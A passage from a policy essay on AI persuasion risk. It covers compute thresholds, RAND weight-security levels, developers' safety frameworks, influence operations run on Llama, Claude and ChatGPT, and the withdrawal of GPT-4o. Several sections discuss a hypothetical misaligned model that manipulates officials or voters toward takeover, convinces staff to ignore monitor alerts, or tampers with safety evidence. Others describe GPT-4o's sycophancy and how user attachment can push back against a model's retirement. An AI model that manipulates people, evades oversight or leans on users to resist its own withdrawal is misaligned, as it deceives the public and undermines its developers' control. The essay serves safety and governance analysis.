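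The threshold also has to keep the number of regulated models manageable. The experts who led the drafting of the European code assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, making it easier for developers to contest the presumption, or using measures other than compute. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to an update. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and work on the criteria for systemic risk among the tasks to set aside. For persuasion, it would be better to prioritize the criteria and set aside the threshold review. Better criteria could help the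 Commission designate a dangerous model below the threshold, while a higher threshold would exempt additional persuasive models from testing.

The best argument for the present European threshold is that it covers the models people use. The drafters name OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models above it, and newer flagship models presumably exceed it too. Because popular assistants already have large audiences, a law that covers a few companies could cover most of the political conversations people have with AI.

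This makes the law more useful against an authorised model than against an outside copy. An authorised model has a developer that must test it, keep monitoring it and answer to a regulator. Once someone else runs a copy, that developer may have no way to observe or stop it. The security provisions in the European code and California's SB 53 cover only unreleased weights, so they don't prevent this if the developer publishes the weights. Under SB 53, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, so a developer might not have to report a stolen model that was winning followers without injuring anyone.

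## How Google DeepMind's safety framework protects the weights of manipulative models

A developer can't recall stolen weights, so protection against a copy outside its control depends mostly on preventing the theft. Google DeepMind, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, recommends a specific level of security for the weights of models that are good at manipulating people. Google justifies this modest level with two claims about persuasion, without giving evidence for either.

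### RAND's five security levels

Developers protect weights by keeping few copies in few places, and by letting staff and customers use a model without being able to read the numbers inside it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) listed 38 ways attackers could get past such measures, including guessing passwords, bribing employees and storming the building. After interviewing about thirty experts, the team defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the last.

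| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people for sensitive access |
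| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of the weights while in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except for production use, eight independent layers of security |

Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it, and the cost rises steeply. RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to reach it.

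The limits on outbound data speed work because frontier models are large. At 10 megabytes a second, copying one terabyte of weights takes more than a day, which gives a security team time to notice. Copying an 8-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight would take under half an hour. The limits therefore protect less if a small model is persuasive enough, as the UK experiments suggest one may be in single conversations.

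Protecting the weights also doesn't protect knowledge of how to make a model persuasive. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that people can pass on some technical insights in a brief conversation. The UK researchers' method of choosing among replies is already public.

### What counts as a manipulative model

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. Flynn, King and Dragan announced a level for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, keeps that level and recommends stronger security.

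A model reaches this level if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change" what they believe and how they act in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified. It must also be reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale as a result, compared with a world without generative AI.

The experiments so far can't show whether today's models reach this level, because a survey about public policy isn't really a high-stakes context. Google's framework doesn't list the contexts it has identified or say how large a change must be to count as substantial. It calls the level exploratory and says further research may change it considerably.

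### Why manipulation gets level 2+

Google recommends Security Level 2+ for manipulation, hacking and weapons risks, and stronger security for models that speed up AI research. Security Level 2+ is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These measures include background checks, a team that watches for insider threats, and staff who can respond to incidents at any hour.

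| Ability | Recommended level | Reason for strong security | Reason against going further |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build | The people the model would help most are unlikely to be highly capable thieves |
| Helping with cyberattacks | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage |
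| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | None given | Harm comes more slowly, and social defences are viable |
| Substantially accelerating AI research | 3 | A thief could progress to more powerful models, with long-lasting effects | The acceleration comes from models combined with workflows, so the weights alone matter less |
| Fully automating AI research teams | 4 | A thief with enough compute could soon reach far greater capabilities | None: the risk justifies the cost |

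Google says level 3 may add measures to stop anyone from gaining access alone. An AI system or a human spy that had persuaded one engineer might then need to persuade a second. A company that stops at level 2+ may catch the engineer through monitoring, but it has less protection if one person's permission is enough to gain access.

The security level recommended for manipulation may not determine how well a company protects its best models. A company has to protect a model's weights as a whole, so a model that also accelerated AI research would call for level 3 however persuasive it was. The levels are also recommendations, so Google can accept weaker security if it considers that security adequate, for example because other developers apply the same level to similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

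### Is the harm slow enough to stop?

Google's framework cites no evidence that manipulation causes harm more slowly. The experiments offer some support for this claim if a copy of the model is stolen. The thief would have to find an audience, which is much harder than finding chips, and keep talking to the same people because the effects of manipulation fade.

A model that persuades millions of people at once is therefore more likely to be an authorised model with an existing audience. In the earlier example, 12 million people asked a popular assistant about politics in one week. If slanted answers changed the vote of one in a hundred of them, 120,000 votes would change. If this happened in the last week before a close election, people might not find out in time to respond. So the claim that the harm would be slow is weakest for authorised models, which weight security doesn't restrain.

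The slowness of the harm also helps only if somebody notices the harm and can act. A campaign that takes two years gives a government more time than a power cut does, but the government may not notice it, because a gradual shift in public opinion looks much like ordinary politics.

### Would social defences work?

Google doesn't specify which social defences it means. Journalists might expose a campaign, opponents might answer it, or people might learn to discount what chatbots tell them. These defences are plausible, and because persuasive effects fade, opponents would have time to reply. But in the UK experiments, models that made less accurate claims could still be highly persuasive, so people's ability to spot falsehoods wasn't much protection. Those experiments also had no reporters, political opponents or rival AI systems to answer the model, so we can't infer from them how well a whole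 society would cope.

The argument barely applies to a model that targets a few decision-makers, because Google refers only to social defences against "large-scale misuse". If a model advises a finance minister in private, journalists and opponents don't know what it has said, so they can't report it or argue against it. The minister's colleagues, civil servants and the courts may still object, so requiring several people to agree to major decisions would probably help more than public scepticism. Winning the minister's trust may take months, but the harm could still come quickly after that, since the minister can sign an order in a minute.

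Google stops at 2+ for weapons models because it expects those who would benefit most from one to be poorly equipped to steal it. This reasoning doesn't apply to manipulative models, whose users include governments. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms have used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. A government that wanted to steal such a model might have hackers of the kind that SL4 and SL5, but not 2+, are designed to stop.

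A better argument for 2+ is that a thief might not gain much by stealing the model. Google says higher security has limited benefit when publicly available models with weaker protection are about as capable. That seems true of persuasion in a single conversation, where small models are nearly as persuasive as large ones. It would not be true of a model that was unusually good at influencing officials over months or years. If a developer found that a model had this ability, level 3 or 4 would be easier to justify than 2+.

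### A model that persuades for its own ends

Google defines the manipulation level as a misuse risk, in which a person uses the model to manipulate others. A misaligned model that persuades people for its own ends falls under a separate part of the framework, on AI research and misalignment.

Google DeepMind's safety framework includes an early-warning level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level if it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google then periodically assesses the danger, taking into account the model's tendencies and existing defences, and if necessary adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. At this stage, Google recommends no particular RAND security level, only security that it judges adequate.

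A misaligned persuader needs both the ability to influence people and an aim of its own. Google's manipulation level concerns the ability, while its misalignment assessment concerns stealth and behaviour. Evaluators could find moderate results on each and still underestimate the risk from the two together. For example, a model that is poor at evading monitors might not need to evade them if it can convince the staff who read the alerts that nothing is wrong. Google could consider this in a misalignment assessment, but neither definition requires it to.

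The split also leaves a possible gap inside the company. Google requires deployment safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model externally. The misalignment rules cover high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. An executive's request for strategy advice might not count as high-risk, even though the heads of AI companies would be valuable targets for an AI persuader.

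### An authorised model has no need to escape

Weight security guards against theft and keeps copies of the weights from leaving the developer's systems. It does not stop an authorised model from talking to its users, because the developer runs it for that purpose. A company could therefore reach SL5 and still offer a manipulative assistant to a billion people. RAND explicitly excluded misuse of legitimate access from its study.

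Even strict limits on outgoing data would do little to prevent persuasion. At roughly four bytes per token, a 10,000-token conversation is about 40 kilobytes. An AI adviser that had a conversation of that length with a minister every day for ten years would send less than 150 megabytes. A limit low enough to block those conversations would make the model useless as an assistant.

Weight security still has some value against an authorised model because, as Google notes, it also protects against a model copying itself out of the developer's systems. Unless the weights are already public, this keeps every copy where the developer can switch it off.

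Deployment controls therefore have to restrain an authorised model. For misuse, Google's examples include training the model to refuse requests, monitoring conversations, moderating accounts and verifying users. These are reasonable ways to stop a human operator who wants help with a propaganda campaign. Verifying users does nothing to stop a misaligned model, because the users are its targets. Google's measures for misalignment are more relevant, and include auditing the model, limiting what it can do, and training it further to correct its aims.

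### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

Most developers have no threshold for persuasion. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies as of December 2025. Only Google DeepMind and the chipmaker Nvidia list manipulation or persuasion among the threats they cover.

OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of four categories in its original framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced these with three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its published rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

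When OpenAI changed its rules, its recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under the old rules, OpenAI would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk (Fortune, 2025), so a higher persuasion rating could have blocked a release. The change removed that possible obstacle, though this may not have been the motive.

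OpenAI's new criteria give a more principled reason for excluding persuasion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. By excluding persuasion, OpenAI in effect judged that it failed at least one of these criteria. Ordinary political persuasion may well fail the last one, since its effects take time and usually fade. A takeover would meet it, however slowly it happened, because a takeover is irreversible by definition.

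OpenAI returned to manipulation in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about legal compliance. The framework lists manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets three risk tiers for each of the others but none for manipulation, although the European code asks companies to define measurable tiers for every systemic risk they identify. OpenAI says its approach is still at an early stage, and that monitoring after release may be a better response than testing beforehand.

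Monitoring suits influence campaigns run through OpenAI's own service, where staff can see and close the accounts, but it can't detect anything a stolen copy does. By testing models before release, the company could also learn which weights most need protection in time to protect them. But OpenAI requires some safeguards for all unreleased weights, including encryption and approval by more than one person, so their security doesn't depend entirely on a manipulation test.

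Later changes have not been about persuasion. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise its Preparedness Framework because of advances in hacking and the need for stronger evidence that its models are aligned. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 changes.

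### Anthropic treats manipulation as a sign of misalignment

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but has no separate threshold for persuasion. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

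Anthropic discusses manipulation under misalignment, which is almost the reverse of Google's approach. It recommends that developers make a strong case that their models won't carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. That case may include evidence that the models don't tend to deceive or manipulate users. Anthropic also warns that more capable models might manipulate the evidence people use to judge the models' safety.

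This threshold comes closer to covering the persuader that matters most for a takeover. Anthropic says it may eventually apply to AI systems used in government, which would include the adviser from earlier. But an adviser that argued honestly for its own preferred policies might not count as a saboteur. Anthropic suggests security roughly in line with SL4 for the most dangerous weapons and research capabilities, but names no RAND level for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It also says it can't commit alone to following its recommendations for the whole industry.

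Anthropic's Usage Policy applies to people who use Claude to manipulate others. Anthropic revised it in October 2026, and the new version took effect on 12 November. It combines existing bans on fake accounts, hidden sponsorship and tools for influence campaigns into one section that covers both political and commercial deception. These rules give Anthropic grounds to act against a human operator, but a misaligned model isn't a customer, and it would make little sense to respond by banning the person it is persuading.

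In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judges that the forms of misalignment it considers most relevant to customers' use of its models are less likely to cause a catastrophe through that use than inside the company. This is reasonable for sabotage, because a model inside the company may be able to tamper with its successors, but it is less convincing for persuasion, because most of the voters and officials a model might influence are outside it.

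## Influence operations that run on open-weight models

Account bans and well-guarded weights help only while the developer decides who runs the model. Meta gave up that control over Llama 3 when it published the model's weights in April 2024. That October, the Washington Post reported that a Russian influence network was running a version of Llama 3 on its own servers, with money from Russian military intelligence.

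### CopyCop moves to its own servers

The network that researchers call CopyCop or Storm-1516 runs fake news sites that attack Ukraine and the Western leaders who support it. The threat research company Recorded Future concludes in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely operates the sites with support from Russian military intelligence.

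CopyCop was already using AI in May 2024, when it registered 120 new sites in three days. Recorded Future (2024) counted more than 1,000 invented journalists on them. In its 2025 analysis, the company concludes that CopyCop now runs its own models instead of relying on Western AI services, and that it probably uses an altered Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights that refuses far fewer requests than Meta's original. The company doesn't name the model used for the May 2024 sites in that analysis.

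The evidence that CopyCop runs on an open-weight model is circumstantial but fairly good. Stray chatbot text on CopyCop's pages mentions a knowledge cutoff close to Llama's. Dougan has spoken publicly about an altered Llama model, and in a French television interview he showed a script that calls software for running models locally.

CopyCop shows that an operator who dislikes hosted models can do without them. At a Moscow round table in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased against Russia's point of view. He had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to retrain them on. Recorded Future mentions no ban that pushed CopyCop off a hosted model, so the case doesn't show an operator escaping a ban.

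The network had set up more than 300 sites in 2025 by mid-September, including about 140 that posed as French news outlets and 94 aimed at Germany's election. It had also started publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Recorded Future gives no total for the articles, but most seem to have been filler. The operators used the model to rewrite real news so that a site would look active until they needed it for a story of their own, such as a faked interview with a whistleblower. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried original CopyCop material or appeared on social media.

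The planted stories did much better than the filler. Pro-Russian influencers spread them, and they regularly reached Category Three or Four on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of reach from the Brookings Institution. The scale runs from Category One, where content stays in one community on one platform, to Category Six, where it leads to a policy response or a call for violence. CopyCop therefore had a real audience, but Llama helped win it mostly by supplying background content. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) had already found that social media users did little to amplify AI-written text.

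Running its own model also made CopyCop more error-prone. Sometimes the model returned a request for clearer instructions instead of an article, and the request appeared on the site as news. Recorded Future thinks altered local models probably make such errors more likely. The problem is unlikely to last, because the best open-weight models of late 2026 are far more capable than a small one from 2024.

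### What the developer of a hosted model can see

Anthropic found an operation that worked much like CopyCop but ran on Claude. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Like CopyCop, the agency rewrote real journalism with a political slant, but it changed sides depending on who was paying.

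The agency worked through a Claude account, so Anthropic could read its instructions, connect all the sites to one operator and shut the account before the sites had found much of an audience. CopyCop ran on open-weight models, so Meta could not read its prompts or cut off its access. Recorded Future had to reconstruct the operation from the outside by tracing shared servers, batches of domain registrations and throwaway email addresses.

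Hosted models can also refuse requests. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write scripts for a local radio station and contracts that required the station's staff to be loyal to Russia. Claude refused to name real people as militants, which could have led security forces to target them. The operator switched to anonymous sources and carried on.

Bans have similar limits. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake stories for rural viewers, noting that "no one knows the news is fake." Anthropic expects him to try again. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a ban on accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. OpenAI could see the operators asking ChatGPT to hide signs that they were Russian. But the institute's articles hadn't come from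 OpenAI's models, and 34 of the 36 that OpenAI checked were copies of other people's work. The institute's website kept publishing after the ban, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

Operators can also take refused work elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT would not help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI still learned much about the wider effort because the same person asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. If one of those models runs on the operator's own server, OpenAI cannot see that stage.

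### Reach depends mostly on distribution

For a long time, AI-assisted campaigns reached almost nobody. None of the first five that OpenAI disrupted scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Anthropic's September 2026 report rates eight of its nine cases: one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four.

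Two campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, were more successful. In *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, Johnson (2026) reports that OpenAI put a Russian campaign in Category Five and an Iranian one in Category Four. The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with small and medium outlets, though readers often ignored them. The Russians ran a fake Latin American research centre and used ChatGPT for reports on wages, hiring and firing. They also spread a faked recording about water cuts in La Paz, which the Bolivian government had to deny.

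| Operation | Model | Work the AI did | Breakout category | Developer's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CopyCop | Llama 3, on its own servers | Rewrote news for its sites | Three to Four, for planted stories | None possible |
| French advertising agency | Claude | Wrote 8,913 articles | Two | Banned the account |
| Central African radio station | Claude | Wrote scripts and staff contracts | Four | Banned the account |
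| International Burke Institute | ChatGPT | Wrote social media posts | Low end of Three | Banned the accounts |
| Latin American research centre | ChatGPT | Wrote internal reports, faked documents | Five | Banned the accounts |

The choice of model doesn't explain these scores. CopyCop probably had a weaker model than the French agency and still reached more people. The successful campaigns had influencers, a radio transmitter or local staff, which fits the earlier finding that attention is harder to get than computing power. The research centre's Latin American employees produced much of its material without knowing that Russians were behind it (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

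Those employees are more relevant to takeover than the number of views, because they did real work for an invented boss. Human operators were in charge throughout, but much of their ChatGPT use was for office work that an open-weight model could also do.

CopyCop's use of Llama shows that deployment controls failed to keep a capable model away from a determined operator. It is weak evidence that the model persuaded anyone, since even a high Breakout score measures attention, not changed minds. Known operations are also a biased sample, because developers find campaigns that use their own services, while outsiders identified CopyCop's model partly because the operators were careless. A more careful network with a better model might not appear in the statistics.

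The scale also doesn't measure private persuasion. In one of Anthropic's cases, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two because its public material stayed mostly within the group's own channels. A model that privately won over a finance minister could score just as low.

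### Nobody can recall published weights

If Anthropic discovers that Claude is too willing to write propaganda, it can retrain or withdraw the model, or add a filter, and the change reaches every customer at once. Meta can do the same for the Llama models that it hosts. It can also take down its download page or publish a safer version, but the copy that CopyCop already has will keep working as before. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes releasing weights as irreversible for this reason.

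The same would be true if the model itself were misaligned. Its developer might discover the fault a year after release and warn everyone, and careful companies would replace their copies. But anyone who hadn't heard the warning, or whom the model had persuaded to ignore it, would keep theirs. Governments could still act against the servers, domain names and social media accounts that a persuader uses, but they would have to find them one at a time.

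The decision to withhold weights therefore matters most before each release, and its value depends on how soon another developer publishes a comparable model. AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to the House Select Committee on China, cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. That estimate compares countries, but the gap between open and closed models is probably similar, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the leading American models are closed.

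For persuasion in a single conversation, a seven-month lag may hardly matter. Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. At that rate, compute grows by a factor of about 2.2 in seven months, which adds about 0.6 percentage points of persuasive effect on the slope from the UK experiments. Better post-training could make the real gap several times larger, and this estimate doesn't cover planning a long campaign.

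### American companies and Chinese weights

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They found that firms across the economy already use these models and that much of this use is hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). The models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as capable as frontier models, and the chairs say no American open-weight model competes at that price and performance.

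Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that one assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts each day. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, which helps explain why the use of Chinese models is hard to track.

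The chairs compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. They warn that removing the models later would take years and cost billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The comparison is reasonable on dependence but less so on control, because Alibaba can't switch off or update a copy that Airbnb runs on servers it rents. The worry has to be about what is already in the weights, and the chairs also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss.

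A hidden slant would be worrying in a model that people already use, because nobody would have to advertise to reach them. Airbnb's assistant, for example, has about 1.1 million interactions every two weeks. It would have few natural chances to bring up politics, since people ask it about bookings. But the same weights may also be running in products where politics does come up, and no single developer can monitor all of those products.

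In their first group of recommendations, the chairs propose building an American alternative. This would reduce dependence on China and might be a good idea for that reason, but it would not keep capable models from people who run influence operations, and would probably help them. CopyCop, for example, seems to have used an American model.

### Cheaper for followers, better for leaders

Models would spread even if nobody published weights, because training them gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues describe the process with two functions:

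performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The inner function, f_h, converts money into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The outer one, f_a, converts operations into performance and improves as researchers find better algorithms. As both improve, a given level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

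They cite estimates that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that the number of operations needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition halved every nine months. If language models followed the same trends, a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost roughly $8 million in two years and $620,000 in four. Somebody with $1 million to spend would have to wait about three and a half years to train it. If a rival developer published comparable weights after seven months, that person could use them then and pay nothing for training.

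Meanwhile, the company with $100 million would have trained a better model. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the largest investors to meet dangerous capabilities first, and want governments to watch those investors closely. Controls on compute and weights can lengthen the period in which only a few companies have a capability, but they don't keep it scarce forever.

Pilz and colleagues say the value of a lead in performance depends on two conditions. Followers catch up if performance has a ceiling, as they did with programs that read handwritten digits. But even a slight advantage can bring outsized rewards when rivals compete directly, as in law or trading. Persuading strangers in a single chat looks closer to a task with a ceiling, given the shallow slope in the UK experiments. Two AI advisers competing for the same minister's trust would be closer to direct competition.

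### What defenders could do with a lead

A company with the strongest model can use its lead to defend against hacking, by finding and fixing flaws in important software before weaker models find them. Pilz and colleagues give this example, but warn that in biotechnology attackers may keep the advantage even when defenders have a better model.

Voters can't be patched against persuasion the way software can be patched against an attack. A better model could write rebuttals faster, but that wouldn't help the rebuttals reach the people who saw the original message. The idea of a government using the most persuasive model available on its own citizens is also uncomfortable, even if the aim is to protect them. If that model were misaligned, the government would have given it the audience it needs for a takeover by persuasion.

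Finding covert campaigns is a more promising use of a lead. A strong model could compare thousands of news sites and find those that rewrite the same articles within minutes of one another, as the French agency's did. This should work against networks like CopyCop whatever model they run, because they have to publish to influence anyone, but it wouldn't expose a private conversation with an official.

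Developers can also protect the assistants that people already consult. Dougan has said that he wants to feed Russian narratives into AI models. Recorded Future warns that a chatbot may treat a CopyCop story as confirmed because several sites in the network repeat it. If this worked, an operator running a small model on a private server could reach the users of the most popular assistants. The companies that host those assistants can exclude known CopyCop sites from search results and training data, so control over a hosted model has some value even against an operator who has stopped using one.

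The defences most relevant to takeover, such as requiring several people to approve a major decision, depend on officials having enough time to adopt them rather than on having a better model. Seven months is a short time for that. For comparison, New York's amended AI law takes effect about nine months after the governor signed it.

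## Withdrawing a deployed model: GPT-4o and two Anthropic models

A developer can switch off a model that it hosts, so withdrawal is the most direct control on an authorised model. Meta can't do this to the copy of Llama that CopyCop runs. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days because users objected, and didn't retire it until six months later. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to its two newest models, and every customer lost access the same evening. Neither case involved an attempted takeover, but they show how quickly a company can withdraw a model and what can make it hesitate.

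### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, and most users could no longer select GPT-4o. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI gave no notice, and that old GPT-4o conversations would open in GPT-5. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal.

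GPT-4o already had a reputation for flattery. After an update in April 2025, it told one user that they might be close to being among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. OpenAI went back to a March version, but that version still flattered people and agreed with them too readily, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. A March 2025 version tested by the UK researchers moved opinions more than GPT-4.5 or Grok 3 did. So users may have been fighting to keep one of the more persuasive models available at the time, though nobody has tested whether the qualities that make people fond of a model also change their minds about politics.

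In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model partway through a conversation if it turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had picked. This was a kind of partial withdrawal, because people who had won GPT-4o back could lose it in the conversations they cared about most.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model earlier because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth, but newer models now had more adjustable personalities and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Sherwood News' *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI also withdrew the model because it had failed to control the model's harmful effects and wanted people to use safer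 ones. A California judge had combined thirteen lawsuits alleging harm from ChatGPT, at least some of them tied to GPT-4o. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the lawsuits or the harms, but both reasons may well be true.

This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision, but it retired GPT-4o only from ChatGPT. Outside developers could still build on a version from November 2024, though OpenAI withdrew a later one on 17 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to replace the model.

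### How many people were attached to it

OpenAI said that 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, but didn't say how many people that was. Quiroz-Gutierrez put the number at about 100,000, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. Dupré, a reporter at Futurism, applied the 0.1% to a reported 800 million weekly users and got hundreds of thousands. Daily users are the better base for a daily percentage, but 100 million seems low for a service with 800 million weekly users, so the true figure is probably between the two. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so the share of them who did must have been well above 0.1%.

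Two studies looked at posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One person who had named the model Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, the most common reason, at 37%, was trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship. Only 2% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives.

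These are the views of people who joined a protest, so they are weak evidence of what the average user thinks. The posts Lai studied came from just 381 accounts, and those Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts that posted about ten times each. Wu also used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts.

Users also become attached to chatbots other than GPT-4o. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compares users' reactions to the switch to GPT-5 with reactions to the earlier removal of erotic roleplay from Replika, a companion app. Replika's users reacted with more sadness and a stronger sense of loss. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to want the old version back.

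None of this is evidence that GPT-4o sought its own survival. Lai and Wu studied what users wrote, not what the model had told them, and people can grow fond of a model that has no aims. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a 2026 comparison of GPT models, mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. That would be a problem even if neither the model nor its developer wanted it.

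### Why the first removal failed

OpenAI gave way in August but held firm in February, even though Wu found that posting peaked around the final retirement. Far fewer people were affected in February. In August, OpenAI took away a model that had been everyone's default the day before. By February, nearly all users had moved to newer models, and OpenAI had spent six months trying to give those models the warmth that people missed.

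The way OpenAI removed the model probably mattered too. Lai found that 52% of posts using words such as "forced" or "imposed" also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of other posts. This is weak evidence because only 31 posts used such words. A study described in *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) is better evidence. In that study, warning people before an immersive AI interaction ended reduced their feelings of loss, especially among those who were most attached.

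A company retiring an ordinary model should therefore give notice and keep the model available for a while. Doing this with a misaligned model would be dangerous, because the model would keep talking to its users for weeks after its developer had decided that it shouldn't. The developer would have to remove it suddenly, and a sudden removal provoked the successful protest in August.

OpenAI could have removed GPT-4o on any of the 190 days between the first removal and the last. It kept the model because paying customers wanted it and because it did not treat the danger as an emergency. A company with clear proof that its model was trying to take power would presumably act faster, but if the model were persuasive, the proof might well be unclear. People who liked the model would think the company was taking away a good product.

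### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, it received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using both models, including those living in America and those working for Anthropic. The law firm Spencer Fane says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply (*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to the two models that evening. Its older models stayed online.

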